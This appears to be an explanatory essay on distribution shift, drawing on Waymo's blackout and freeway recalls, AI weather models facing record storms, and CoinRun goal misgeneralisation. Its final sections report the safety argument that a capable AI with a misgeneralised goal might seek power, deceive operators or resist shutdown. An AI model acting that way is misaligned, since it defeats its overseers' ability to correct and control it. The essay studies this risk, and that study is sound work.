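
A simple calculation shows why a check can work in a small outage and fail in a large one. Let Z be the average time that a car drives between one request and the next, and let c be the number of requests that the staff can answer per minute. A waiting car sends no further requests. If too many cars are moving, requests arrive faster than the staff can answer them, and more cars end up waiting. This continues until

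number of moving cars = c × Z

Suppose a car meets a dark signal every two minutes and asks for confirmation at one in five, so Z is ten minutes. If the staff can answer ten requests a minute (c), they can keep about 100 cars moving. In an outage that affects 50 cars, about five requests arrive each minute and the staff answer nearly all of them at once. In an outage that affects 400 cars, about 300 are waiting at any time, each for about half an hour. These numbers are invented, but a backlog forms whenever the affected cars outnumber c × Z.

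Each car in the larger outage met the same kind of signal as in the smaller one and asked for help just as readily, and the staff's answers could be just as good. A test that scored each crossing separately would find no difference, but the number of requests reaching the staff each minute had changed. An ordinary accuracy figure assumes that cases are independent, and these were not, because a single power cut caused all the requests. This also means that the growth of Waymo's fleet, which had passed 2,500 cars nationally, made the old check less reliable even if the software stayed the same.

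The problem is worse on real streets than the formula suggests, because a stopped car also delays the traffic behind it. Smith noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. If the staff respond first to a car at the back of a jam, it still can't move, so they may need to free the cars in a particular order. That is hard if the system handles each car separately.

Waymo's main remedy was a software update that gives the cars information about regional power outages, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. In the example, if cars send requests half as often, Z doubles and the same staff can keep 200 cars moving. But people then check fewer of the software's decisions, including any that are wrong. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University and a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, wants the government to require backup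 remote staff instead. That would raise c, but the operator would have to pay people who have little to do on most days.

The overload was more predictable than a new disease or a new spam tactic. Waymo knew how many cars it had, how often they asked for help at traffic lights without power and how quickly its staff could answer, so it could have estimated in advance how large an outage the staff could handle. Smith calls the conditions unusual but foreseeable. He and a colleague, Matt Wansley, had already called for emergency plans that account for remote assistants being overwhelmed.

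### Closed freeway lanes, April to November 2026

Four months after the blackout, Waymo's cars began to have trouble with freeway construction. The sequence up to July comes from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, and from an amended version. The later counts come from press accounts of a further recall report, chiefly those by Rivers and by Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. A recall here is a formal notice of a safety defect. Waymo owns all the cars and can change their software itself.

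| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo then restricts freeway driving until it has made changes. |
| May 18 | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo restricts freeway driving again. |
| June 8 | Waymo decides on a recall, which covers 3,871 vehicles. |
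| June 16–29 | Waymo installs new software on the cars, and freeway driving resumes from June 25. |
| October 1 – November 6 | Cars enter closed freeway lanes in eight more incidents. |
| November 6 | Waymo updates the software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. |
| November 9 | Three cars enter lanes that cones mark as closed. |
| November 11 | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state. |
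| November 17 | Waymo announces that it has paused freeway driving in its other markets as well. |
| November 19 | Waymo files two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. |

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, based its order on "recurring incursions" into zones where construction crews were working, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The DMV cited two recent incidents. In one, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Associated Press dates this to November 5, but KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* places it in the following week, so it is unclear whether these are the three cars of November 9. In the other, a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Highway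 280 in San Francisco, briefly driving onto the shoulder.

One of the two November recalls concerns the closed lanes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from those incidents, and at the end of November it was still working on a fix. The other recall followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the car obeyed the officer's signals until something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo finished updating the software for this problem on November 6, before it filed the recall.

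The June software was meant to solve the construction problem. According to NHTSA's amended report, it improved how cars recognized construction zones, gave a higher priority to avoiding them, and slowed a car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars away from planned closures and made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered one. All the cars had the new software by June 29, but cars still entered closed lanes in the autumn.

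These counts don't show whether the June update helped, because the public accounts give only the number of closed lanes the cars entered, not how many they encountered before and after it. If the cars encountered many more closures in the autumn, 11 entries could be an improvement. But a fix that lowers the failure rate may still leave it too high to keep crews working in those lanes safe.

Waymo also updated its software in late 2025 to make its cars stop for school buses with flashing red lights. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed. Most of the violations NHTSA is examining happened after Waymo said it had installed the update.

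### What is known about the cause

Public documents don't show whether the cars failed because closed lanes were rare in their training data. The federal recall form has a space for the cause of a defect, and Waymo left it blank in the June report, in the July amendment and in an earlier report on flooded roads. None of the three mentions training data.

The June report describes two ways in which a car could end up in a construction zone. It might fail to recognise the zone, or it might give too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. Having too few examples of closed lanes in the training data could explain either failure. The second could also result from a mistake in how engineers set the priorities, which more examples would not correct.

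On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. A system that only warned of unfamiliar scenes would not have solved this problem, because the software still needed a suitable response to the warning.

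It is therefore safer to call the freeway incidents failures in a new area of operation than proven effects of distribution shift. Waymo had opened freeway rides to the public only months before. Whatever the training data contained, the company's earlier record came mostly from other roads and could not show how often the cars would enter closed freeway lanes.

### Narrowing the operating domain

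On the day of the flood incident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving at times and places where faster roads had a raised risk of flooding. The recall followed in May and covered 3,791 vehicles. Waymo had not yet developed a permanent fix, and NHTSA reminded the company that it would have to file a description of one.

This remedy narrows the operating domain, the conditions in which the operator allows the system to run. In the formula for overall error, (1 − w) e_old + w e_new, w is the share of cases that are of the new kind and e_new is the error rate on them. Better software lowers e_new, while narrowing the domain lowers w, ideally to zero. An operator can narrow the domain within hours, without knowing why the system fails. Waymo did the same for closed lanes when it took its cars off freeways in May and again in November.

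However, an operator can exclude a condition only if it can predict where or when the condition will occur. Weather forecasts give some warning of floods, and road agencies announce many closures beforehand, but nobody can predict a day ahead where a police traffic break or a crash will close a lane. To be sure of avoiding such closures, Waymo had to exclude all freeways, even though nothing was wrong on the great majority of freeway miles.

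Waymo had offered freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Passengers there now have slower trips on city streets. Those streets have more junctions and pedestrians than freeways, so avoiding one danger may increase exposure to others. The pause also stops the driverless fleet from gaining more freeway experience, although Waymo plans to continue testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

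Waymo suspended service after the blackout had begun, so its cars were already in the condition it was trying to exclude. Hundreds of cars can't leave a jammed city at once, and any car that parks instead still has to find a space.

Above all, an operator can exclude a dangerous condition only after someone has thought of it. It can exclude floods after the first flood, for example, or freeways after a series of closed lanes. In April 2026, after cars in Phoenix had driven past signs on closed ramps, Waymo limited freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. In May, cars in the Bay Area entered closed lanes by passing between cones in the next lane. The April changes may have dealt with the ramps, but they didn't prevent the Bay Area incidents.

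### The demand for proof about the next emergency

Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of automated vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told Reuters that after the bad response to the blackout, regulators should demand "some sort of proof that the earthquake scenario will be handled properly". An earthquake could cut power to the whole city, damage roads and disrupt the wireless network that remote help depends on, while emergency vehicles would have a greater need for clear streets. Koopman and Cummings both want companies to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets grow beyond a certain size.

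Waymo replies that its cars have made the roads safer overall. It calls the November recalls "standard steps" in refining its technology and points to its lower crash rate, especially for crashes that people cause through impairment, distraction or error. If the company's figures are right, taking all the cars off the road because of these incidents would probably lead to more injuries, since people would make many of the same trips in cars with human drivers. Requiring proof that the cars can handle every conceivable emergency would have the same effect, because no company could provide it.

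The crash record isn't enough to answer Koopman's question, though. Suppose Waymo's cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers in ordinary conditions. If they drove one mile in a thousand in conditions where they crashed 100 times as often as the average human driver, they would still have 85% fewer serious crashes overall. The average can therefore stay excellent even if the cars do very badly in rare emergencies. The cars may also fail together in an emergency, because they run much the same software and depend on the same remote staff.

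The lack of collisions in closed lanes is only somewhat reassuring. Even if the 11 autumn entries were independent of one another, the absence of collisions would rule out only a collision risk above about 24% per entry.

Koopman's demand is reasonable if it covers only emergencies that people can already describe. Waymo could test its remote staff without waiting for an earthquake, for example by sending them simulated requests from every car in a city at once or by cutting the wireless link to cars on a closed course. It could then publish how many cars the staff kept moving and what the others did while they waited. Smith also wants the company to explain what went wrong in each incident, what it still doesn't know, and when it has put a fix in place.

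California has moved part of the way towards this. After the blackout, the DMV said it was writing rules for remote drivers and discussing emergency response with the companies. Its freeway order will stay in force until Waymo shows it has corrected the problems. Paoletto reports that this includes showing that the cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. The order doesn't apply to city streets, where the blackout happened and Waymo still carries passengers.

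## AI weather models and storms stronger than any in their training data

Outsiders can choose what an AI weather model trains on because the usual data are public, whereas they can't tell how many closed lanes were in Waymo's training data. A team can delete every strong storm from the weather data, train a model on the rest, and test it on strong storms.

### How an AI weather model learns

A physics-based weather model starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state and uses equations of motion to calculate its state a short time later. It repeats this step until it reaches the day being forecast. It uses the same equations even when the resulting wind would break a record.

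An AI weather model learns the step from examples. Most such models train on ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes by combining old observations with a physics model. FourCastNet, an AI model from the chip maker Nvidia, describes the atmosphere with 20 variables, such as pressure and wind, at points all over the globe. It calculates

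x(t + 6 hours) = M(x(t), θ)

where x(t) is the state at time t and θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. Training adjusts θ until the calculated states are close to the ones ERA5 shows six hours later. To forecast five days ahead, the program feeds its own output back in and takes 20 such steps.

AI weather models run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than physics-based ones, and the best have been more accurate up to ten days ahead by the usual average scores. But the strongest storms are rare and hardly affect an average over the whole globe.

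### Training without strong storms

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether FourCastNet could forecast the strongest tropical cyclones after training only on weaker ones. Tropical cyclones include hurricanes and typhoons. Forecasters rank hurricanes from Category 1 to Category 5. A lower pressure at the centre means a stronger storm.

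The team started with ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. They deleted every snapshot in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), along with the two snapshots before it. Category 3 begins at roughly that pressure in ERA5. The deletions removed a quarter of the data, including every storm of Category 3 or above.

A model trained on less data might do worse for that reason alone. The team therefore made a control set with the same size and mix of seasons by deleting data at random while keeping all the strong storms. Two more sets each lacked strong storms from just one region, either the tropical western Pacific or the tropical North Atlantic. Including the complete data, there were five training sets. The team trained five copies of FourCastNet on each, with different random starts, for a total of 25 models.

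The team tested the models on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that met their definition of Category 5, a central pressure in ERA5 that stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. For each storm, they ran every copy of the model from 51 slightly different starting states, which gave 255 forecasts per training set.

One of the storms was 2023's Hurricane Lee, whose winds increased by 85 mph in 24 hours. The models trained on the complete data and those trained on the control set forecast this strengthening fairly well, though about a day late, and almost all of their forecasts reached Category 5. The models trained without strong storms forecast that Lee would weaken at first and then slowly regain strength. None of their 255 forecasts showed Lee's pressure falling below 980 hPa within five days, so they indicated a moderate Category 3 storm.

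The other storms followed the same pattern. If a forecast began a day before the storm reached 988 hPa, these models predicted that it would strengthen for about a day and then nearly stop strengthening, with the pressure barely going below 980 hPa. If the forecast began a day after the storm reached 988 hPa, they predicted that it would weaken, back towards the pressures in their training data. A few runs reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break down.

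A user could not have detected this problem from the ordinary scores. Models trained on the complete set, the control set and the set without strong storms were about equally accurate on global weather, tropical weather and storms of Categories 1 and 2. They also forecast the paths of the Category 5 storms about equally well. For many image classifiers, ordinary accuracy was a good guide to accuracy after a shift, but here models with similar ordinary accuracy differed enormously on the strongest storms. Comparing copies of a model would not have revealed the problem either, because all five copies of FourCastNet forecast that Lee would stay much weaker than it did. The copies of the eye-disease network, by contrast, differed more on photographs from an unfamiliar camera.

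### Help from other places

Every training set still contained plenty of storms with pressures below 988 hPa, because such storms are common in the middle latitudes, but they didn't help the model forecast strong tropical cyclones. A tropical cyclone gets its energy from moist air that rises and releases heat, and its winds are strongest near the centre. Storms in the middle latitudes get their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, and often have low pressure without strong winds.

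Training on strong storms from another tropical ocean did help. Models trained without the strong storms of only the western Pacific, or only the North Atlantic, forecast strengthening for every test storm in that ocean and often predicted pressures well below 970 hPa. They were generally less accurate than the models trained on all the data, but for three of the 13 western Pacific storms the results were similar. Sun and colleagues found this transfer between oceans surprising, because the inputs contain indirect information about location and the model could have learned patterns that applied to only one ocean.

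They also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a basic law of such storms. Away from the ground, the pull of the low pressure should balance the centrifugal force and the effect of the Earth's rotation:

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Here r is the distance from the centre, V is the wind speed around it, Z is the height of a surface of equal pressure, g is gravity and f depends on latitude. The two sides match in ERA5, but within about 200 km of the centre they did not match in FourCastNet's forecasts, whether or not the model had trained on strong storms. The models trained on the complete data still forecast strong storms fairly well, so this mismatch is probably not the main reason the others failed. Building the law into the model might therefore not fix the problem.

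### The case that AI models can't forecast records

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested several newer models on far more events than Sun and colleagues, who tested one model on one kind of event. They compared three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi), plus versions of the first two for everyday forecasting, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast.

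A record here means a temperature or wind speed at a point on land that went beyond anything in ERA5 for that point and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. By this count, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although one heatwave can produce many heat records at neighbouring points and times.

Across all weather in 2020, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. But HRES did better on record heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time (the time between a forecast and the weather it describes). The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. The results for 2018 were similar.

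Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation, and that their forecasts behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme local value in the training data. In the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, Zhang says AI models tend to be "limited to extreme values already observed in the past". The paper recommends running physics-based and AI models side by side.

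### Why a good forecast can miss most records

Two papers from October 2026 dispute this conclusion: Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, and Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*. Both start from the way the AI models in Zhang's study learned. Each of those models gives a single forecast, and training minimises its squared error. If the true outcome is Y and the forecast is a, the expected squared error is

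E[(Y − a)²] = Var(Y) + (E[Y] − a)²

The first term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the best choice of a is E[Y], the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow is equally likely to be 36°C or 42°C, and the local record is 40°C. A model trained this way should forecast 39°C, which is below the record, even if it has correctly learned that there is a 50% chance of breaking it.

The other objection is about how the test cases were chosen. Suppose that on each of many days, the temperature follows a bell curve with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C. An ideal forecaster knows this and always forecasts 38°C. The record is again 40°C.

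| Days counted | Share of all days | Average temperature | Average shortfall of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| All days | 100% | 38.0°C | 0.0°C |
| Above 40°C | 16% | 41.1°C | 3.1°C |
| Above 42°C | 2.3% | 42.7°C | 4.7°C |
| Above 44°C | 0.13% | 44.6°C | 6.6°C |

Nothing is wrong with the forecaster's predictions, but because they are forecasts of the average, they are too low on the days that turn out hottest. This makes the forecaster seem to underestimate records, and by more the further a new record exceeds the old one, which is the pattern Zhang and colleagues found. A worse forecaster who added 3°C to every forecast would look almost perfect on the days above 40°C, because a test on only those days leaves out all the false alarms. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma.

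Zhang and colleagues knew about the dilemma, so they also used measures that count false alarms and compared HRES with GraphCast on cases where both had forecast a record. HRES still performed better. These checks answer part of the criticism, but a model that forecasts the average will also predict too few records, so counting the records it predicts still puts it at a disadvantage.

Averaging also can't explain all of HRES's advantage, which was largest at short lead times, when the possible outcomes are still close together and averaging should matter least. Some of that short-range advantage may come from the data used as the truth. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues scored the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of current conditions from which HRES starts. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the test for 2020 on a coarser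 grid. For heat and cold records two days ahead, all three AI models beat HRES when every model was scored against ERA5, but HRES beat all three when every model was scored against the operational analysis. HRES did best on the strength of wind records with either dataset.

*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) avoids the averaging problem by recalibrating every model's single forecasts in the same way before scoring them. After recalibration, GraphCast and FuXi were the most informative about extremes in most settings, and the ranking hardly changed at thresholds high enough to count as records. However, the recalibration uses the same cases as the scoring, so forecasts of future weather may not get the full benefit.

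### Ensembles and the records they missed

A fairer test is to check the probability a model gave for breaking the record. Forecasters get probabilities from an ensemble, a set of runs that each give one possible outcome. If 10 of 50 runs break the record, the forecast probability is 20%.

Wessel and colleagues compared forecasts of heat over land in 2022, made 12 hours to five days ahead, from two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, and ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. They also included a version of the physics-based ensemble with a standard statistical correction. Their measures included the share of heat records that were hotter than every run in the ensemble and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a record, 0 for none). The Brier score covers every case, so it also reflects false alarms.

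| Ensemble | Heat records above every run | Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 39–45% | baseline |
| Physics-based, corrected | 9–16% | 14% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% |

On July 19, 2022, London was hotter than any physics-based run had predicted, even in the forecast made 12 hours earlier. But the AI ensembles, particularly WeatherGen, gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the actual one.

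The share of missed records is weaker evidence about extrapolation than it looks, because a simple correction, fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019, reduced the physics-based ensemble's misses to the level of the AI models. Most of the ensemble's misses therefore came from runs that were too cool and too similar to one another. Both AI models also beat the corrected ensemble on the Brier score, which is better evidence about extrapolation.

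The AI models' advantage was smaller when forecasts were checked against thermometer readings. At 5,778 weather stations, 50–52% of heat records were above every AI run, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble. When forecasts were checked against ERA5, the AI models lost most of their lead and did worse than the physics-based ensemble on some scores. ERA5 and the operational analysis often contain different heat records. For 2022, ERA5 has about 623,000 and the operational analysis about 796,000, but only 317,000 are in both.

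### Further beyond the record, and wind

Van Velthoven and colleagues also looked at how far beyond the record the weather went. They compared four AI ensembles with the physics-based one for 2022, using records from 1979 to 2021 and forecasts two to ten days ahead. Their main score was

score = ∫ from u to ∞ of [F(z) − 1{x ≤ z}]² dz

where u is the threshold, x is the actual temperature, F(z) is the forecast probability of a temperature no higher than z, and 1{x ≤ z} is 1 if the actual temperature was no higher than z and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. A forecast that gives no probability to temperatures above u has a score of zero on a day without a record, and a false alarm raises it. The team first set u at the old record and then raised it in steps. The unit was the standard deviation of the month's highest temperature from year to year at that place.

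Two days ahead, the AI ensembles' scores for heat were 18–34% better than the physics-based ensemble's at the old record and 55–62% better two units beyond it. A cap on AI forecasts would be expected to shrink this advantage, not widen it. But only 28 heat cases in the year went that far, and some of them probably came from the same heatwave. Most of the improvement came from days when no such record occurred, because the physics-based ensemble forecast these extreme records about eight times as often as they occurred. On those 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's full forecasts were 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble's. The thresholds also came from ERA5, which may put a physics model with a slightly different climate at a disadvantage.

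The results for cold are more convincing. For cold two units beyond the old record, the four AI ensembles' two-day forecasts were 20–42% better, and all four did better on the extreme cold that actually occurred.

The AI ensembles had more trouble with wind. In two-day forecasts at the old record, three of them were 16–19% better than the physics-based ensemble, but the fourth, a small version of Google DeepMind's GenCast, was 29% worse. In ten-day forecasts two units beyond the record, two of those three were also worse than the physics-based ensemble, by about 5%. Only ArchesWeatherGen did better than it throughout. Wessel and colleagues tested only temperature, so their paper can't settle the question for wind.

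### Which claim about extrapolation survives

Some AI weather models can forecast temperatures beyond the records in their training data. Several ensembles trained on past weather gave better probabilities of record heat and cold than a leading physics-based system, though the size of their advantage depends on which reference data is used.

However, these tests didn't require the models to forecast weather unlike anything in their training data. Heat that breaks a record in London is ordinary in Seville, and a global model's training data includes Seville's weather. Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that a local record may resemble conditions elsewhere, and Wessel and colleagues say that their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation. FourCastNet's success with storms from another ocean shows how training on one region's weather can help a model forecast another's. In a later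 article, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues report that other AI models behaved similarly with extreme rain that was new to one region but common in others.

The storm-removal experiment removed all strong tropical cyclones, in every region, from the training data. Like the record study, it used test cases that turned out extreme. The control models were tested on the same 20 storms, and their training had the same design and the same amount of data. They forecast the storms fairly well, while the models trained without strong cyclones did not. Averaging and the choice of test cases affected both groups, so neither can explain this difference.

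A better objection is that the deletion removed the moments when a storm crossed 988 hPa but kept the storms that came close without crossing it. The models may therefore have wrongly learned that storms stop strengthening near that pressure. A natural record has no such cut-off, so a model trained on one might do somewhat better with the first storm stronger than any in the record. The experiment also used an older model that makes single forecasts, and nobody in this dispute has retrained one of the new ensemble models without strong storms.

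A narrower claim still holds. An AI weather model can fail badly on a class of event if its training data contains no example of that class from anywhere, or of anything with similar physics, even while its ordinary scores remain as good as ever. The evidence for this is strong for FourCastNet and tropical cyclones. Sun and colleagues expect it to hold for other AI weather models, which learn in much the same way, but that is still a prediction.

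Giving rare storms more weight in training can't help if the data contain none. Sun and colleagues suggest generating storms stronger than any on record with physics-based models and adding them to the training data, though these storms would first need to fit into realistic global weather.

### The 2026 hurricane season

According to WeatherNation's *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up* (2026), the Atlantic had one hurricane in the 2026 season instead of the usual seven, while the eastern Pacific had eight major hurricanes, twice the average, and three of them reached Category 5. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) links this contrast to a very strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific.

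*The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that, up to September 6, Google DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific with smaller errors than any other publicly available model. Five days ahead, its errors were up to 30% smaller than those of the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. The center had begun using the model in its own forecasts the year before, according to *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026).

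In October, Hurricane Isaias struck near Destin, Florida. Three days before landfall, DeepMind's model predicted the time to within a few hours and came closest to the correct location. The main physics-based ensembles put the landfall too far west and at least a day too late, according to Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*.

Results for storm strength were more mixed. DeepMind's model was about as accurate as the official forecasts, and a method that combines several models and corrects their biases did best. Lowry calls ECMWF's AI model "absolutely atrocious" at forecasting strength, with errors larger than those of a simple estimate from past storms. In August ECMWF introduced a correction that cut the error to about a third in tests on the 2025 season, but so far it applies only to the single forecast, not the ensemble.

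This difference between track and strength fits the storm-removal experiment, in which models trained without strong storms still forecast the tracks well. A storm's path depends mostly on large-scale winds, which are common, so a model has many examples to learn from even if the storm is exceptional.

The training data also understate how strong these storms are. In ERA5 the average Category 5 storm has a central pressure above 970 hPa, while aircraft measured 892 hPa in Hurricane Polo in September 2026. A model can reproduce ERA5 perfectly and still forecast storms that are too weak, and a held-out test on ERA5 won't reveal this error. Jamaica Gleaner's *Why AI has trouble predicting hurricane intensity* (2026) argues that discussions of improving AI forecasts focus on models and hardware, although the data are crucial. *WeatherNext 3* describes DeepMind's newest model, which also trains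 on weather station readings and satellite estimates of rain, partly because AI models inherit the biases of reconstructions like ERA5.

Polo had the second-lowest pressure on record in the eastern Pacific, after Hurricane Patricia in 2015. According to Gerard (2026), in *Polo undergoes extreme rapid intensification, becomes second most intense hurricane on record*, all the models had suggested for days that conditions favoured rapid strengthening, but none predicted how strong the storm would become or how quickly it would strengthen. Since the physics-based models also failed to predict this, Polo is not evidence of a limit specific to AI.

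## Game agents and language models on unfamiliar tasks

The FourCastNet models trained on data without strong storms forecast those storms badly. A system that chooses actions can also fail after a shift by keeping its skill but using it to do something its developers never wanted. The standard example comes from a simple video game.

### The coin that moved

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training makes those that lead to reward more likely. Reaching the coin earned 10 points and ended the level, and nothing else earned points. In every training level the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. A program generated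 the levels, so an agent couldn't succeed by memorising a few layouts.

The team then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. During training, "go right" and "get the coin" had earned the same reward, so the rewards did not determine which rule the agents learned. This is an example of underspecification.

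Much of this failure doesn't show in the raw score, because an agent that runs right will often hit the coin by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The small difference could come from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

To find out what their agents had learned instead, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, and a visible coin did not significantly change them. The critic and the part that chooses actions had learned different wrong rules from the same rewards.

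Agents learned wrong rules in other games too. An agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it went for the gem 89% of the time. Its training had not established whether colour or shape mattered. Another agent was rewarded only for opening chests, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. It sometimes tried to collect the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it already had.

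### Keeping the skill and losing the goal

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation and contrast it with a failure of capability, in which an agent in new conditions gets stuck or acts at random. To tell the two apart formally, they compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. Let p_agt(τ) be the probability of that path if the agent is pursuing some goal, averaged over the possible goals, and p_dev(τ) its probability if the agent is following a fixed routine with no goal. Goal misgeneralisation means that the agent earns little reward and

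p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

They calculated both probabilities in a small grid world. When an agent walked efficiently to the goal's old location, its path was about eight million times as likely under the first explanation as under the second. When an agent got stuck because its starting point had moved, the probability that it was pursuing a goal was only 7%. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so in CoinRun the diagnosis depends on experiments like the one with the passable wall.

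The distinction matters because both failures count the same in an error rate. An agent that gets stuck can cause accidents, but one that competently pursues the wrong goal can use its skill to cause much worse outcomes. More skill doesn't correct the wrong goal, since a better CoinRun player gets past the coin sooner. Checking the reward for mistakes would not have revealed the problem either, because the reward was for the coin, as the developers intended.

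### A few moved coins in training

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure, and moving it more often reduced it further. If an agent that ignores the coin still hits 55% of randomly placed coins, it misses the other 45%, which is 0.9% of all coins when 2% are placed at random. An otherwise perfect agent with the wrong goal would then score 99.1%, compared with 100% for one with the right goal. Training repeats this small penalty over a very large number of levels, so it may change what the agent learns even though someone comparing the two scores might dismiss the difference.

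*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could later find them anywhere. In a maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner, then repeated the training with the cheese placed at random within larger and larger regions around that corner. These agents, however, kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

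Variety in training helps only if it separates the intended goal from the misleading clue. The original CoinRun levels varied enormously in layout, which taught the agents to handle new obstacles. But the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agents didn't have to learn to seek the coin itself. Developers can fix this easily if they know which clue is misleading, but otherwise they may add a lot of variety without fixing it.

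An agent called ACE learned from the changed levels without receiving rewards there. *CoinRun* describes it going back for a coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck. Developers still need access to the new conditions before they can use this method.

### From low stakes to high stakes

Safety researchers use results like these in an argument about much more capable systems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave an early version of the argument and listed distribution shift among five practical research problems. One of its examples was a cleaning robot whose habits, learned in an office, could be dangerous on a factory floor, mainly because it had not learned about factories. Langosco and colleagues add the possibility that a system understands its new surroundings well but pursues the wrong goal.

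Developers train and test systems in situations where mistakes do little harm. In these situations, many different goals lead to the same good behaviour, because good behaviour earns reward. Some situations will arise only in use, such as a real opportunity for a system to stop its operators from shutting it down. Different goals may then lead to different actions, and developers can't tell from the earlier record which goal the system has. Langosco and colleagues warn that a capable system with the wrong goal might seek power or deceive its operators, since both would help it achieve almost any goal.

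High-stakes cases can be rare enough to vanish from an accuracy figure and still account for most of the expected harm. Let w be their share of all decisions, e the error rate and h the harm done by an error. Then

expected harm per decision = (1 − w) e_low h_low + w e_high h_high

Suppose one decision in a million is high-stakes, and an error on it does a million times as much harm as an error on an ordinary decision. If a system gets 0.1% of ordinary decisions and 50% of high-stakes decisions wrong, the high-stakes errors add 0.00005 percentage points to its overall error rate but cause about 500 times as much expected harm as all the other errors combined.

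CoinRun supports one step of this argument well: a system trained on a correct reward can learn a different goal and still have an excellent record. It is weak evidence of how often this happens, because the researchers fixed the coin's position during training and then chose the shift most likely to expose the mistake. The agents were also small networks playing a game, with no way of deceiving anyone. The argument therefore establishes that good behaviour in low-stakes use puts no limit on e_high, but concluding that e_high is likely to be large requires other evidence.

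### The reply from broad training

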